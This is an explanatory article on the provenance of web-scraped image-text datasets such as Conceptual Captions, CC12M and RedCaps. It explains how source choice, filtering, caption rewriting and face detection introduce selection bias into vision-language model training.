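# Where web-scraped image-text training data comes from, and how the choice of sources shapes what models learn

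## How image-text datasets are made and where selection bias enters

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that handles pictures and words together. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about a chart, or find the image that fits a description. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides such a model into three parts: a visual encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers (its features); a language model; and a mechanism that connects the two. Developers train these models on millions or billions of images from the web, each paired with text.

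An image-text pair, the basic training example, is an image and the text found with it. People wrote most of these texts for other people, not to train models. *RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) shows pairs from the discussion site Reddit, where one user captioned a bird photo "male northern cardinal" and another captioned a picture in a forum for Shiba Inu dogs "mlem!". Many other pairs use alt-text, which a web page supplies to stand in for an image that cannot be seen. Alt-text is often poor. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) found that most alt-text on Wikipedia was just the image's file name.

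Much of what a model learns about what things look like and what people call them comes from these image-text pairs. The people who choose the websites and the rules for keeping or dropping pairs therefore influence which things the model will recognise and which words it will use for them.

### Two ways to learn from a pair

In caption prediction, the model receives an image and predicts its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image x and a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the training penalty is the sum of −log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) over all the tokens. A token adds more to the penalty when the model gave it a lower probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total.

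Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI first trained a model to predict image captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that this model took three times as long to learn the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a simpler model that predicted which words a text contains regardless of order. Training a model to match images with texts was about four times more efficient than the simpler model, and this approach became CLIP, the name of both the model and the training method.

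CLIP training works on a batch of N pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each text. Comparing every image with every text gives an N × N table of similarities sᵢⱼ, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches elsewhere. For image i the penalty is −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. Each row is in effect a multiple-choice question about which of the N texts belongs to the image. The columns are used in the same way to match each text to an image, and the loss averages the penalties for both directions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,768 candidate texts.

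Caption prediction penalises errors on every token, including those in stock phrases. Matching images to texts instead rewards a model for using whatever distinguishes one text from the others in the batch, so a phrase that half the captions share should contribute little.

A matching model can also serve as a classifier. To sort pet photos by breed, a user puts each breed's name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the one most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on examples of those classes for the task, though its web data may well have included thousands of captioned beagles. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The phrasing of the training captions also affects accuracy. Using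 the sentence instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and Radford and colleagues connect the gain to their training texts, which were rarely a single word.

The other common test is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the trained model and fit a simple linear classifier on its features for a set of labelled images, to find out what those features contain. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network, because retraining can compensate for, and so hide, what the model failed to learn from its original data. On most of their test sets, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier trained on all the labels. Part of such a gap can come from names missing from the captions. If no caption named a make of car, a model might still separate Chevrolets from Fords by shape. A probe would detect that, but zero-shot accuracy would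 suffer because the model could not connect the shape with the name.

Caption prediction has since regained much of its standing. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained captioning and contrastive models on the same billion pairs with about the same compute. The captioners were still worse at zero-shot classification, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They did better on tests where word order matters. Their encoders also worked better when connected to a model that generates text, scoring 62.2% against 56.5% on questions that require reading text in an image. *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning* lists the widely used SigLIP 2 encoder among those that now include captioning in their training, and *OpenVision 2* (2025) presents encoders trained only on the caption loss.

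The choice of pretraining method may matter less than it once did. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders pretrained on the same pool of data by matching images with text, by two forms of captioning and by a method that ignores the text. As long as this pretraining took no more than 15% of the total compute, the finished multimodal models performed about equally well, and about as well as one whose encoder had no separate pretraining. The experiment didn't vary the data, so it can't show how much the choice of data matters, but it does give a reason to examine the data as well as the training method when two published models behave differently.

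### Four steps, each of which changes the mix

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it before use. For an image-text dataset, that record should cover four steps.

Dataset builders first choose a site, community or crawl from which to take image-text pairs. The makers of SBU, an early dataset, searched the photo-sharing site Flickr with preset keywords, while Desai and colleagues took captions from 350 hand-picked Reddit communities. The choice of source determines whose posts are included. Reddit's users, for example, were 69% male, compared with 49% of US adults. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, built largely from words common in English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. This cap limits the most popular subjects, so the 400 million pairs are spread more evenly across subjects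 than the web they came from. They describe the sites they used only as "a variety of publicly available sources".

Dataset builders then filter the collected pairs, using rules or models to determine which to keep. Many recent datasets are filtered with a CLIP model, which scores how well each image matches its text. Filtering can change the mix of images even when each rule is sensible. Srinivasan and colleagues removed maps from their Wikipedia data because the accompanying text often fitted them badly, and heavily reduced the number of flags, logos and insignia because the same ones recurred often. A model trained on this dataset is therefore exposed to far fewer maps than Wikipedia readers are.

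Dataset builders may then rewrite the text. In Conceptual Captions, a set of filtered alt-texts from Google, "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" were both replaced with "actor". Desai and colleagues found 654 distinct proper nouns that occur at least ten times in Conceptual Captions, and 38,405 in RedCaps, which has less than four times as many image-text pairs.

The effects of filtering and rewriting are hard to separate after the fact. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor to Conceptual Captions made with looser filters and almost no rewriting. Occurrences of "jellyfish" rose from 456 to 2,901, "mangosteen" from 0 to 212 and "Zanzibar" from 0 to 1,138. The new set is 3.7 times larger, so growth alone would have taken "jellyfish" to about 1,700. Looser filtering explains some of the remaining increase, since the jellyfish picture printed in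 the paper would have failed the old rules because its text was nearly all nouns and had no prepositions. The increase for "Zanzibar" is more likely due to less rewriting, because the old pipeline replaced place names.

Rewriting has since gone much further. Brown and colleagues kept the original alt-text for pretraining their encoders, but for the multimodal stage they used captions that another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had generated from the images. The sources of these captions therefore include that model's own training data.

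The last step is release, though OpenAI never released the image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. Many datasets are released as lists of links, so an image that its owner deletes is missing from every later download. By 2021, both SBU and Conceptual Captions had shrunk this way. Two teams that download the same dataset in different years may therefore train on different mixes of images.

### Selection bias in numbers

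Selection bias is a systematic difference between the data kept and the population that people take them to represent. Statisticians describe it with a variable that has two values, kept and not kept, as *How to be fair?* (2024) does in a study of biased training data. Write x for an image and t for its text. Bayes' rule then gives the mix after selection:

p(x,t | kept) = p(kept | x,t) p(x,t) / p(kept)

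Here p(x,t) is the share of pairs that were of a given kind before selection, p(kept | x,t) is the chance that a pair of that kind is kept, and p(kept) is the share of all pairs that are kept. Selection increases a kind's share of the dataset when p(kept | x,t) is above p(kept), and reduces it when it is below.

Suppose a crawl yields 1,000 image-text pairs, of which 900 are product shots from online shops and 100 are photos people took at home. A filter keeps 10% of the product shots and 60% of the home photos. That leaves 90 product shots and 60 home photos, so the share of home photos rises from 10% to 40%. A ban on captions that contain prices might be enough to cause this shift, even if the filter has no rule about home photos.

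In principle, reweighting the surviving examples can undo this. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses the standard method, which gives each surviving example the weight p(kept) / p(kept | x,t) during training. In the example, a home photo gets 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 and a product shot gets 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. The 60 home photos then count as 15 and the 90 product shots as 135, which restores the home photos' 10% share.

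Correcting selection bias by reweighting requires knowing, or at least estimating well, the rate at which each kind of example survives selection. A team can measure these rates for its own filter by counting examples before and after filtering, but nobody knows the chance that a given photograph ends up on a page that a given crawler visits. Every rate must also be above zero, because reweighting can't restore examples that selection removed entirely.

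The formula doesn't cover rewriting the text. A rule that replaces every "Chevrolet" with "car" keeps all the image-text pairs but changes what a model can learn from them.

### Biased compared with what

Selection bias exists only relative to a stated target population, so whether the filter in the example did harm depends on what the data should represent. The kept set has four times too many home photos to represent the web as crawled, but it probably has too few to represent the pictures people take with their phones, in which case the filter brought the data closer to the target. Cortes and colleagues define their target as the distribution from which the test cases come, but the makers of web datasets seldom name one.

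A partial exception is YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos and videos under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. To test whether the collection represents "real world photography", Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, compared it with a random sample of 100 million public Flickr items from the same years, whatever their licence. The frequencies of visual concepts, cameras, dates and countries differed by 0.02% on average. This is reassuring, though an average over many rare concepts is bound to be small. The collection does roughly represent Flickr, but comparing it with another Flickr sample can't show how well Flickr represents photography in general.

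"Bias" has other meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a dataset covers the world poorly, with no pictures of mangosteens or hardly any from Zanzibar. It can mean that two datasets differ from each other. It can also mean social bias, the unequal or stereotyped depiction of groups of people. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) distinguish poor coverage from social bias with the example of a dataset that contains only indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but represents the world extremely poorly.

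Two datasets can be similar and still both have poor coverage, although Liu and He treat differences between datasets as mostly a matter of coverage. For example, two random halves of one Flickr collection would look alike and share every gap that Flickr has. If two datasets differ, the difference alone doesn't show which one represents the world better. Good coverage also doesn't remove social bias, since a perfectly representative sample of web pages would reproduce the stereotypes on those pages.

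The table lists the main datasets in this literature and their sources. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma et al., 2018) gives the source of its dataset as "billions of webpages", which Desai and colleagues call unspecified. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Size according to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBU | Flickr, by keyword search | about 1 million pairs | Srinivasan and colleagues |
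| YFCC100M | Flickr, Creative Commons items | 99.2 million photos, 0.8 million videos | Thomee and colleagues |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and Conceptual 12M | unspecified web pages | 3.3 million and 12.4 million pairs | Changpinyo and colleagues |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 12.0 million pairs | Desai and colleagues |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 37.6 million examples, 11.5 million distinct images | Srinivasan and colleagues |
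| LAION | Common Crawl | 2 billion pairs | Liu and He |
| DataComp | Common Crawl | 1 billion pairs | Liu and He |

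## Conceptual Captions: filtered alt-text from unnamed web pages

Google built Conceptual Captions to train programs that describe a picture in one sentence. The usual training set for this task, MS-COCO, had about 120,000 images with captions that people had written for the purpose. Sharma et al. wanted many more images and more varied ones, so they collected alt-text from the web and wrote rules to keep the small part that reads like a description. They started with over 5 billion images from about 1 billion English web pages and ended with 3.3 million image-text pairs.

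### What each filter removes

The first filters use only the image. They keep JPEG files that are more than 400 pixels on each side, with the longer side at most twice the shorter. They also drop images that trigger pornography or profanity detectors. Together they remove over 65% of the candidates. Logos, screenshots and diagrams are often PNG or GIF files, so the format rule alone probably increases the share of photographs in the dataset.

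The text filters are much stricter and pass only about 3% of what reaches them. Google's language software labels each word's part of speech. A caption must begin with a capital letter and contain at least one noun, one determiner (such as "a" or "the") and one preposition. Captions fail if they consist mostly of nouns, are repetitive, express strong sentiment or contain a word that appears fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. Sharma et al. show "Ferrari dice" as an example of a rejected text.

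These grammar rules also favour some websites over others. Shops tend to label pictures with product names, while news agencies tend to write sentences, so a press photo of a car is more likely to pass the filters than a shop's photo of the same car. Sharma et al. don't report what share of images passes from each type of site, so nobody outside Google can tell how large this effect is.

The next filter checks that the text fits the image. Google's image classifier gives each picture about 5 to 20 labels from a list of roughly 100,000, and the pair is kept only if some word in the alt-text matches a label. About 60% of the pairs that reach this filter fail. This removes irrelevant text such as "The meaning of life", but it also removes accurate captions of things the classifier doesn't label. For example, "a theorbo from the museum" (a theorbo is a long-necked lute) might be removed, although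 "a man with a theorbo" could pass because "man" matches a label.

Conceptual Captions kept about 3.3 million of 5 billion candidates, or less than 0.07%. Some accounts give the final yield as 0.2%. Both figures come from the original paper, but there 0.2% is the share of candidates that pass the filters described so far. Rewriting the captions then loses about 20% of those pairs, and a rule against rare concepts removes about 45% of the rest. The training, validation and test sets contain 3.4 million pairs in total, which implies about 7.7 million before rewriting, or 0.15% of 5 billion, which rounds to 0.2%. In Google's announcement of the dataset, Sharma et al. put the overall rejection rate at 99.94%, which is consistent with the lower yield.

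### Replacing names with general words

Most of the captions that passed the filters contained proper names. Sharma et al. replaced these with general words, a step they call hypernymization. (A hypernym is a word for a wider class, as "dog" is for "beagle".) Software found each name, looked it up in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and substituted the class listed there. Other rules deleted dates, numbers and many locations. In the examples in Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" becomes "Crowd at a concert" and "Italian cuisine" becomes "cuisine". One alt-text in the paper, which named the singer Demi Lovato, two fashion labels and an awards show, became "pop rock artist wearing a black gown and sandals at awards".

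Sharma et al. removed names from the captions to make them easier to learn. When they trained a model on captions that still had names, it described a photo of the singer Jimmy Barnes in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. Google adds that the pixels often don't contain the information needed to infer a name. Sharma et al. didn't give privacy as a reason in 2018, though Vo's textbook presents the step as a way to remove personal information.

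Nebbia and Kovashka (2023) provide independent support for the idea that names make poor training text. In *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining*, they give the example of a picture of a train captioned "The first refurbished Class 319/4". A model can't learn the word "train" from this pair because the caption doesn't contain it. They found that replacing names with more general terms (hypernymization) in captions from Wikipedia and The New York Times improved pretraining for the object classes they targeted.

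Whether this is worthwhile depends on the model's purpose. It does little harm to a model meant to recognise a cat or a bus, and may help, but it removes the words a model must learn in order to name makes of car.

Nebbia and Kovashka point out that hypernymization can't replace names that the software fails to detect, and that it needs a complete, up-to-date database. In Conceptual Captions, this dependence on the database may have made descriptions vary with fame. Justin Timberlake became "pop artist", but the sculptor Duncan McKellar became "person", even though the alt-text called him an artist. Sharma et al. don't explain the difference, but a missing or thin entry for McKellar in the Knowledge Graph would produce it.

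The last rule removes rare concepts. Sharma et al. counted the concepts in the rewritten captions and kept a caption only if every concept in it had more than 100 mentions. This left around 16,000 concepts. Google lists "baguette", "bridle" and "funnel" among the concepts removed. The rule could therefore discard a good picture of a horse because its caption mentioned the bridle.

### What models learned from the cleaned captions

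Three raters judged each of about 4,000 image-caption pairs from the filtered dataset, and at least two of them called the caption good in 90.3% of cases.

Sharma et al. then trained the same captioning models on either MS-COCO or Conceptual Captions and tested them on 1,000 Flickr images from neither dataset. The stronger type of model produced captions that a majority of raters approved 50.6% of the time when trained on Conceptual Captions and 36.2% of the time when trained on MS-COCO. The MS-COCO models tended to add objects that weren't there, such as a birthday cake, and Sharma et al. suspect this is because MS-COCO images of children at tables nearly always include cake. MS-COCO also contains only natural photographs, and one model trained on it described a cartoon businessman as "a picture of a fish on the side of a car". Conceptual Captions has about 28 times as many images, so its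 size may explain some of the difference.

The ranking was reversed on CIDEr, an automatic metric, with the MS-COCO model scoring 0.359 on the Flickr images and the Conceptual Captions model 0.227. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in captions that people wrote for the same image, giving more weight to unusual phrases. Scores therefore partly depend on whether a model writes in the style of the reference captions.

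### Loosening the filters: Conceptual 12M

Researchers soon began to use Conceptual Captions (CC3M) for general pretraining, where tidy sentences matter less. Changpinyo and colleagues therefore built Conceptual 12M (CC12M) with looser versions of the rules that apply to the image or the text alone. An image's longer side could now be up to 2.5 times its shorter side. Captions no longer needed a preposition or a capital letter, and could be 3 to 256 words long. The rule on rare words became stricter, with the threshold rising from 5 occurrences to 20. The text still had to match one of Google's labels for the image, so CC12M still favours things that Google's classifier can label.

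Conceptual 12M also stopped replacing most names, such as those of places, brands and fictional characters. It still replaced people's names with a placeholder to protect privacy, which changed about 25% of the texts.

CC12M is an imperfect natural experiment in filtering because several rules changed at once, the dataset grew, and the new pairs date from May 2020, when the web was different.

Changpinyo and colleagues report that precision, the share of captions that fit their image well, fell from 90.3% in CC3M to 76.6% in CC12M. The two figures come from different tests. For CC12M, two annotators rated only 100 examples on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a good fit. The margin of error for a sample that small is around 8 points either way. The captions probably did become less accurate, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

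In exchange, CC12M regained many words that CC3M had almost entirely lost. "Chevrolet" went from 1 occurrence to 12,181 and "Pokemon" from 1 to 8,615, which must be mostly because CC12M kept such names. That doesn't explain why ordinary nouns such as "jellyfish" and "quiche" also increased. Growth in the dataset alone would have raised "quiche" from 50 occurrences to about 190, but it rose to 1,109.

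Several rules can remove the same concept. "Mangosteen", for example, never occurs in CC3M. The paper's example caption, "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen", has no preposition, so it would have failed the old text filter. The rule against rare concepts might have removed the word anyway. About 6 million pairs reached that rule, and at CC12M's rate they would have contained roughly 100 mentions of mangosteen, right at the cut-off.

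Changpinyo and colleagues picked these words to illustrate their point. They also counted mentions of 394 object classes that MS-COCO does not cover, which is a better test because the classes come from someone else's list, the captioning benchmark nocaps. The median class appeared 6.7 times as often in CC12M as in CC3M. CC12M is 3.7 times as large, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the change in the mix of content.

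### Does looser filtering produce better models?

The main test used nocaps itself, whose images show about 600 kinds of object, compared with 80 in MS-COCO. Changpinyo and colleagues pretrained a captioning model on CC3M, CC12M or both, then trained it further on MS-COCO captions to teach it the expected style. They removed from CC12M any images that also occur in CC3M. The table gives CIDEr scores on the 4,500 validation images, on a scale 100 times larger than the one used above.

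| Pretraining data | Objects in MS-COCO | Mixed | Objects outside MS-COCO | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8 | 57.1 | 34.1 | 54.7 |
| CC3M | 81.8 | 73.7 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| CC12M | 88.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 87.4 |
| Both | 92.6 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 90.2 |

CC12M beats CC3M by 6.5 points on familiar objects and 26 points on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if its wider coverage were responsible. One model could now write "sumo wrestlers" where others wrote "men". But captions written by people score only 87.1 overall on this test, so scores above that don't show that a model describes images better than people do.

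Without the extra training on MS-COCO, CC12M loses its overall advantage, scoring 27.1 against CC3M's 29.7, although it still does better on unfamiliar objects (41.6 against 37.3). Changpinyo and colleagues attribute CC3M's small lead to its cleaner captions.

The supplement to "Conceptual 12M" reports that pretraining on a random quarter of CC12M, about 3.1 million pairs, gave roughly the same performance as pretraining on CC3M, which is about the same size. Most of CC12M's advantage therefore seems to come from having more pairs, and CC3M's stricter filters seem to have discarded pairs that were about as useful as the ones they kept.

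That doesn't mean filtering is pointless. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, followed Google's collection method but dropped most of the cleaning. Their 1.8 billion pairs include texts such as "file london barge race 2 jpg". They trained a matching model on samples of different sizes and measured how often it ranked a correct caption first for an MS-COCO image:

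- 18.9% with CC3M
- 8.1% with 3 million of the raw pairs
- 15.8% with 6 million
- 23.8% with 12 million

So it took between two and four times as many uncleaned pairs to match the cleaned ones. With the full dataset, the model reached 55.4%, far higher than it did with CC3M.

Together, these experiments suggest that only some of the 2018 rules were useful. The rule that text must match image labels may be one of them, because CC12M kept it and Jia and colleagues did not. This is a guess, because the two papers used different models and tests, and neither removed the rules one at a time.

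### Image addresses without pages

Google released the caption and the image's URL for each pair in CC3M, and later added machine-generated labels for about 2 million of the pairs. The columns that Sharma et al. list in the dataset's repository don't include the URL of the page where the image appeared.

Anyone can therefore count how many images come from each host. Sample rows from the data that Sharma et al. released include addresses at the stock-photo agencies Getty Images, Alamy and 123RF, at Pinterest, and at a golf website, but a few rows are not enough to estimate each host's share. Even a full count would leave some doubt about the sources of the text, since a newspaper might display a picture straight from an agency's server and write its own alt-text.

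Sharma et al. also don't say which billion pages they processed, why they chose those pages, or whether they limited the number of images from any one site. They describe many text rules without giving the cut-offs, such as what counts as a "high noun ratio". Changpinyo et al. give more of their cut-offs but don't describe the crawl either.

Outsiders also can't see what hypernymization removed. Ilharco, Zhang and Baldridge (2019) note in *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* that the dataset doesn't include the original alt-text and that they couldn't redistribute it. Outsiders can't correct the selection bias by reweighting either, because only Google has the rejected pairs needed to estimate the rates at which pairs survived filtering.

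### The claim of no severe biases

Changpinyo and colleagues checked CC12M for bias by looking at which words appear alongside terms for gender, age, race and ethnicity, such as "woman", "old" and "asian", and saw no large biases. They also found that the images came from more than 100,000 web domains, over 40,000 of which contributed more than 10 pairs each. They took these preliminary results as a positive sign that no particular domain or community had introduced severe biases, but warned users in a supplement that risks remained.

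The word counts are weak evidence. The paper gives neither the counts nor a definition of a large bias, so readers can't check the conclusion. Captions also leave out much of what pictures show. If every nurse in the dataset were a woman and the captions just said "nurse", counting the words near "woman" wouldn't detect the imbalance. Finding that kind of bias requires annotating the people in the images, which researchers have since done for Conceptual Captions.

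The number of domains is even weaker evidence, because a single domain could still supply most of the pairs. If 40,000 domains contributed 11 pairs each and another 60,000 contributed one each, they would account for 500,000 pairs, or 4% of the dataset. The other 96% could come from a single stock-photo agency without contradicting the published figures. Nothing suggests that CC12M is that lopsided, but the share of pairs from the largest domains would be far more useful to know than the total number of domains.

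Even if every domain contributed equally, the sample wouldn't necessarily be representative. A hundred thousand English-language sites run by businesses in a few rich countries would still show only a narrow part of the world.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to work out which countries English captions refer to. The captions came from CC12M, DataComp and a re-release of LAION, and mentioned 20 common things such as houses and flags. Of the images they could place, 48.0% were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from all of Africa and 1.8% from South America. A country's share was strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

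These figures pool the three datasets, so CC12M's own shares may differ, although 12 of the top 15 countries were the same in all three. The method also misses every picture whose caption names no place. Some of the imbalance comes from the choice of language, since South America's share was 26.4% in LAION's Spanish captions. Still, a skew this large is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that Changpinyo and colleagues drew from the number of domains. The same audit wouldn't work properly on CC3M, because hypernymization deleted most of the place names.

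### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both datasets are small and old by current standards, but they remain in use. In 2026, Vo still presents them as standard pretraining data and recommends CC12M over CC3M for learning general-purpose features. Vo also lists CC12M among the datasets that developers combine in large training mixtures. Basu and colleagues also describe CC12M as common training data for multimodal models.

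When developers mix CC12M with other datasets, its influence depends on how heavily they weight it. Vo mentions it alongside LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs. If developers sampled the two in proportion to their size, only about one pair in 470 would come from CC12M. They might reasonably repeat CC12M more often because its captions went through more filtering, which would also increase the influence of the preferences of Google's 2018 image classifier.

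The two datasets have also become templates for others. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* introduces PD12M, with 12.4 million public-domain images, and PD3M, with 3.3 million. They match CC12M and CC3M in size and are meant to work with training code written for those datasets, but Spawning selected images differently, filling PD3M with the ones it rated most aesthetically pleasing.

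## RedCaps: captions from 350 hand-picked subreddits

Sharma et al. processed a billion web pages and relied on filters to find the few good captions. Desai and colleagues at the University of Michigan put more of their effort into choosing sources. They took image-text pairs from Reddit, which consists of thousands of topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators. Users give each picture they post a title, which serves as the caption. Their dataset, RedCaps, contains 12.0 million pairs from 350 subreddits, posted between 2008 and 2020.

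### Why people wrote the text

Desai and colleagues argue that the quality of a caption depends on its source and why someone wrote it. Most visitors to a page never see its alt-text, so website owners have little reason to write it well. On Flickr, the photo matters more than the caption. On Reddit, people post a picture with a title to get a reaction from other users, who can downvote what they dislike.

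Phrase counts in the RedCaps paper give the argument some support. Two of the most common three-word phrases in Conceptual Captions (CC3M) are "image may contain" and "may contain person", which suggests that software wrote some of its alt-text. Common phrases in RedCaps include "this is my" and "one of my".

But people who want a reaction don't always describe what is in the picture. In one example from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RedCaps*, someone writes "Found on a friend's property in the Keys FL" and adds that "she" now lives in their house. The post comes from r/airplants, so "she" is presumably an air plant, but the caption doesn't contain the word "plant".

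When Desai and colleagues trained models on RedCaps, they put the subreddit's name, split into words, in front of each caption, so the text for this post would begin with "air plants". Cleaning removed emoji, non-Latin characters and anything in brackets, which left about 12,000 captions empty. The researchers kept those pairs because a model can learn from the subreddit name alone. Reddit is therefore useful as a source partly because its users sort pictures by topic.

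### Choosing the communities

Desai and colleagues looked for subreddits with:

- many posts that contain images
- mostly photographs, rather than memes, drawings or screenshots
- titles that tend to describe the picture, rather than joke or comment on politics
- no adult label, and no ban or quarantine by Reddit
- a main purpose other than sharing pictures of people, such as selfies or celebrity photos

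The RedCaps team gives no numerical cut-offs for these rules, so another team could follow them and end up with a different list. Within each subreddit, they took every picture post that was at least six months old, had a score of 2 or more (upvotes minus downvotes) and wasn't marked as adult content, using only the first picture if a post had several. A Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so it needed only one net upvote from other users, and voting therefore did little to select the best posts.

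The table shows some of the largest communities. In subreddit names, "porn" usually just means attractive photographs of the subject.

| Subject | Communities and number of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| General photography | r/pics 1.9 million, r/mildlyinteresting 731,000, r/itookapicture 327,000 |
| Pets | r/cats 643,000, r/rarepuppers 150,000, r/dogpictures 120,000, r/rabbits 105,000 |
| Food | r/food 393,000, r/foodporn 202,000, r/baking 119,000 |
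| Plants | r/gardening 208,000, r/succulents 201,000, r/houseplants 182,000 |
| Hobbies and possessions | r/sneakers 314,000, r/mechanicalkeyboards 156,000, r/crochet 125,000, r/woodworking 112,000 |
| Scenery | r/earthporn 262,000, r/cityporn 57,000 |

r/pics alone supplies 16% of the dataset. Desai and colleagues chose the communities but didn't limit how much each could contribute, so their sizes depend on what Reddit users like to post. Radford and colleagues, by contrast, took at most 20,000 pairs per query for CLIP. The same cap here would have removed 99% of r/pics. The full list includes 25 communities for particular kinds of dog, with about 660,000 pairs between them. r/pizza has 46,500 pairs and r/chinesefood has 1,800.

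### What the automatic filters cost

These steps produced 13.4 million pairs. To protect people's privacy, Desai and colleagues ran a face detector and dropped the 1.2 million images in which it found a face with a confidence of at least 0.9. They checked 5,000 of those by hand and found that only 32% showed the kind of face they wanted to remove. Most of the others showed masked faces, statues or animals. The detector therefore removed about 0.8 million images in error, or 6% of the data.

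The detector also correctly removed roughly 390,000 images. In a check of 50,000 images that remained, Desai and colleagues found 79 with identifiable faces, which implies about 19,000 in the whole dataset. By these figures, the detector caught about 95% of images with identifiable faces and cut their share of the dataset from around 3% to under 0.2%. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a dataset that isn't meant to describe people.

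The nudity detector was much less precise. It removed 87,000 images, of which only about 1% were pornographic. Most of the others were harmless pictures with a lot of pink or beige. The hand check found nudity in one of 50,000 remaining images, from which Desai and colleagues estimate 240 such images in the full dataset. Because this estimate is based on a single image, the true number could be under ten or over a thousand. A blocklist of about 400 offensive words and phrases removed another 24,000 pairs.

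Losing 0.9 million good images barely affects the dataset's size, but the errors were not random. A statue was much more likely to trigger the face detector than a mountain or a bowl of soup, so RedCaps probably under-represents statues even compared with the chosen subreddits. Pets photographed from the front may be under-represented too, though RedCaps still has plenty of them. Desai and colleagues don't break the errors down by subreddit, and they discarded the pairs these filters removed.

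### Who posts on Reddit

Reddit's users differ from the general population in ways that probably affect what they photograph and how they write about it. Desai and colleagues cite these figures:

| | Reddit users | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 69% | 49% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 58% | 22% |
| College educated | 36% | 28% |
| Politically liberal | 41% | 25% |

All 350 subreddits use mainly English. Desai and colleagues also report that 63% of Reddit users are white and that 49% of the site's desktop traffic comes from the United States. They warn people who use the dataset about these biases but took no steps to correct them.

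The figures describe Reddit as a whole, and the people who post in r/crochet are unlikely to resemble those who post in r/guns. The list of subreddits gives more direct hints about who posts. r/malelivingspace, where men show their homes, has 17,100 pairs, while r/femalelivingspace has 947. r/guns has 99,100, and would probably be much smaller on a site with mostly European users.

Desai and colleagues see signs of geographical diversity in the most frequent proper nouns, which include Chicago, London, California, Texas, Japan, Germany and India. This is weak evidence, because American users who post holiday photos would also write "Japan" often. The American places on the list are cities and states, while most of the others are countries, as one would expect if many of the writers were American.

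Avoiding pictures of people also affected the language of the captions. The nouns "guy", "boy" and "baby" are frequent in RedCaps, and Desai and colleagues found that they often accompany pictures of pets. A model trained on these captions described one animal as "my little guy". This usage is normal on Reddit, but a model trained mostly on examples that pair "boy" with pictures of dogs may not learn what the word usually means.

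### One captioning model, several datasets

To test whether Reddit captions make better training data, Desai and colleagues trained the same captioning model from scratch separately on SBU, CC3M and RedCaps. Each run processed 384 million images, so a model trained on a smaller dataset went through it more times. The full RedCaps is much larger than the 2.9 million CC3M pairs they used, so they also trained on RedCaps-20, the 3.2 million pairs posted in 2020.

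For zero-shot classification, they wrote a caption for each class and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability for the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this test and for linear probes.

| Test (number of classes) | Zero-shot: CC3M | RedCaps-20 | RedCaps | Probe: CC3M | RedCaps-20 | RedCaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets (37) | 15.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 69.9 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
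| Food (101) | 10.9 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| Flowers (102) | 10.1 | 33.5 | 26.2 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Cars (196) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 25.2 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
| Countries (211) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Scenes, SUN397 (397) | 33.3 | 23.9 | 26.8 | 70.0 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Birds (500) | 1.6 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 16.1 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Average | 12.0 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 46.8 | 55.2 | 56.7 |

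RedCaps beat CC3M by wide margins on pets and food but did worse on scenes. Dataset size doesn't explain the advantage, since the smaller RedCaps-20 did about as well as the full set.

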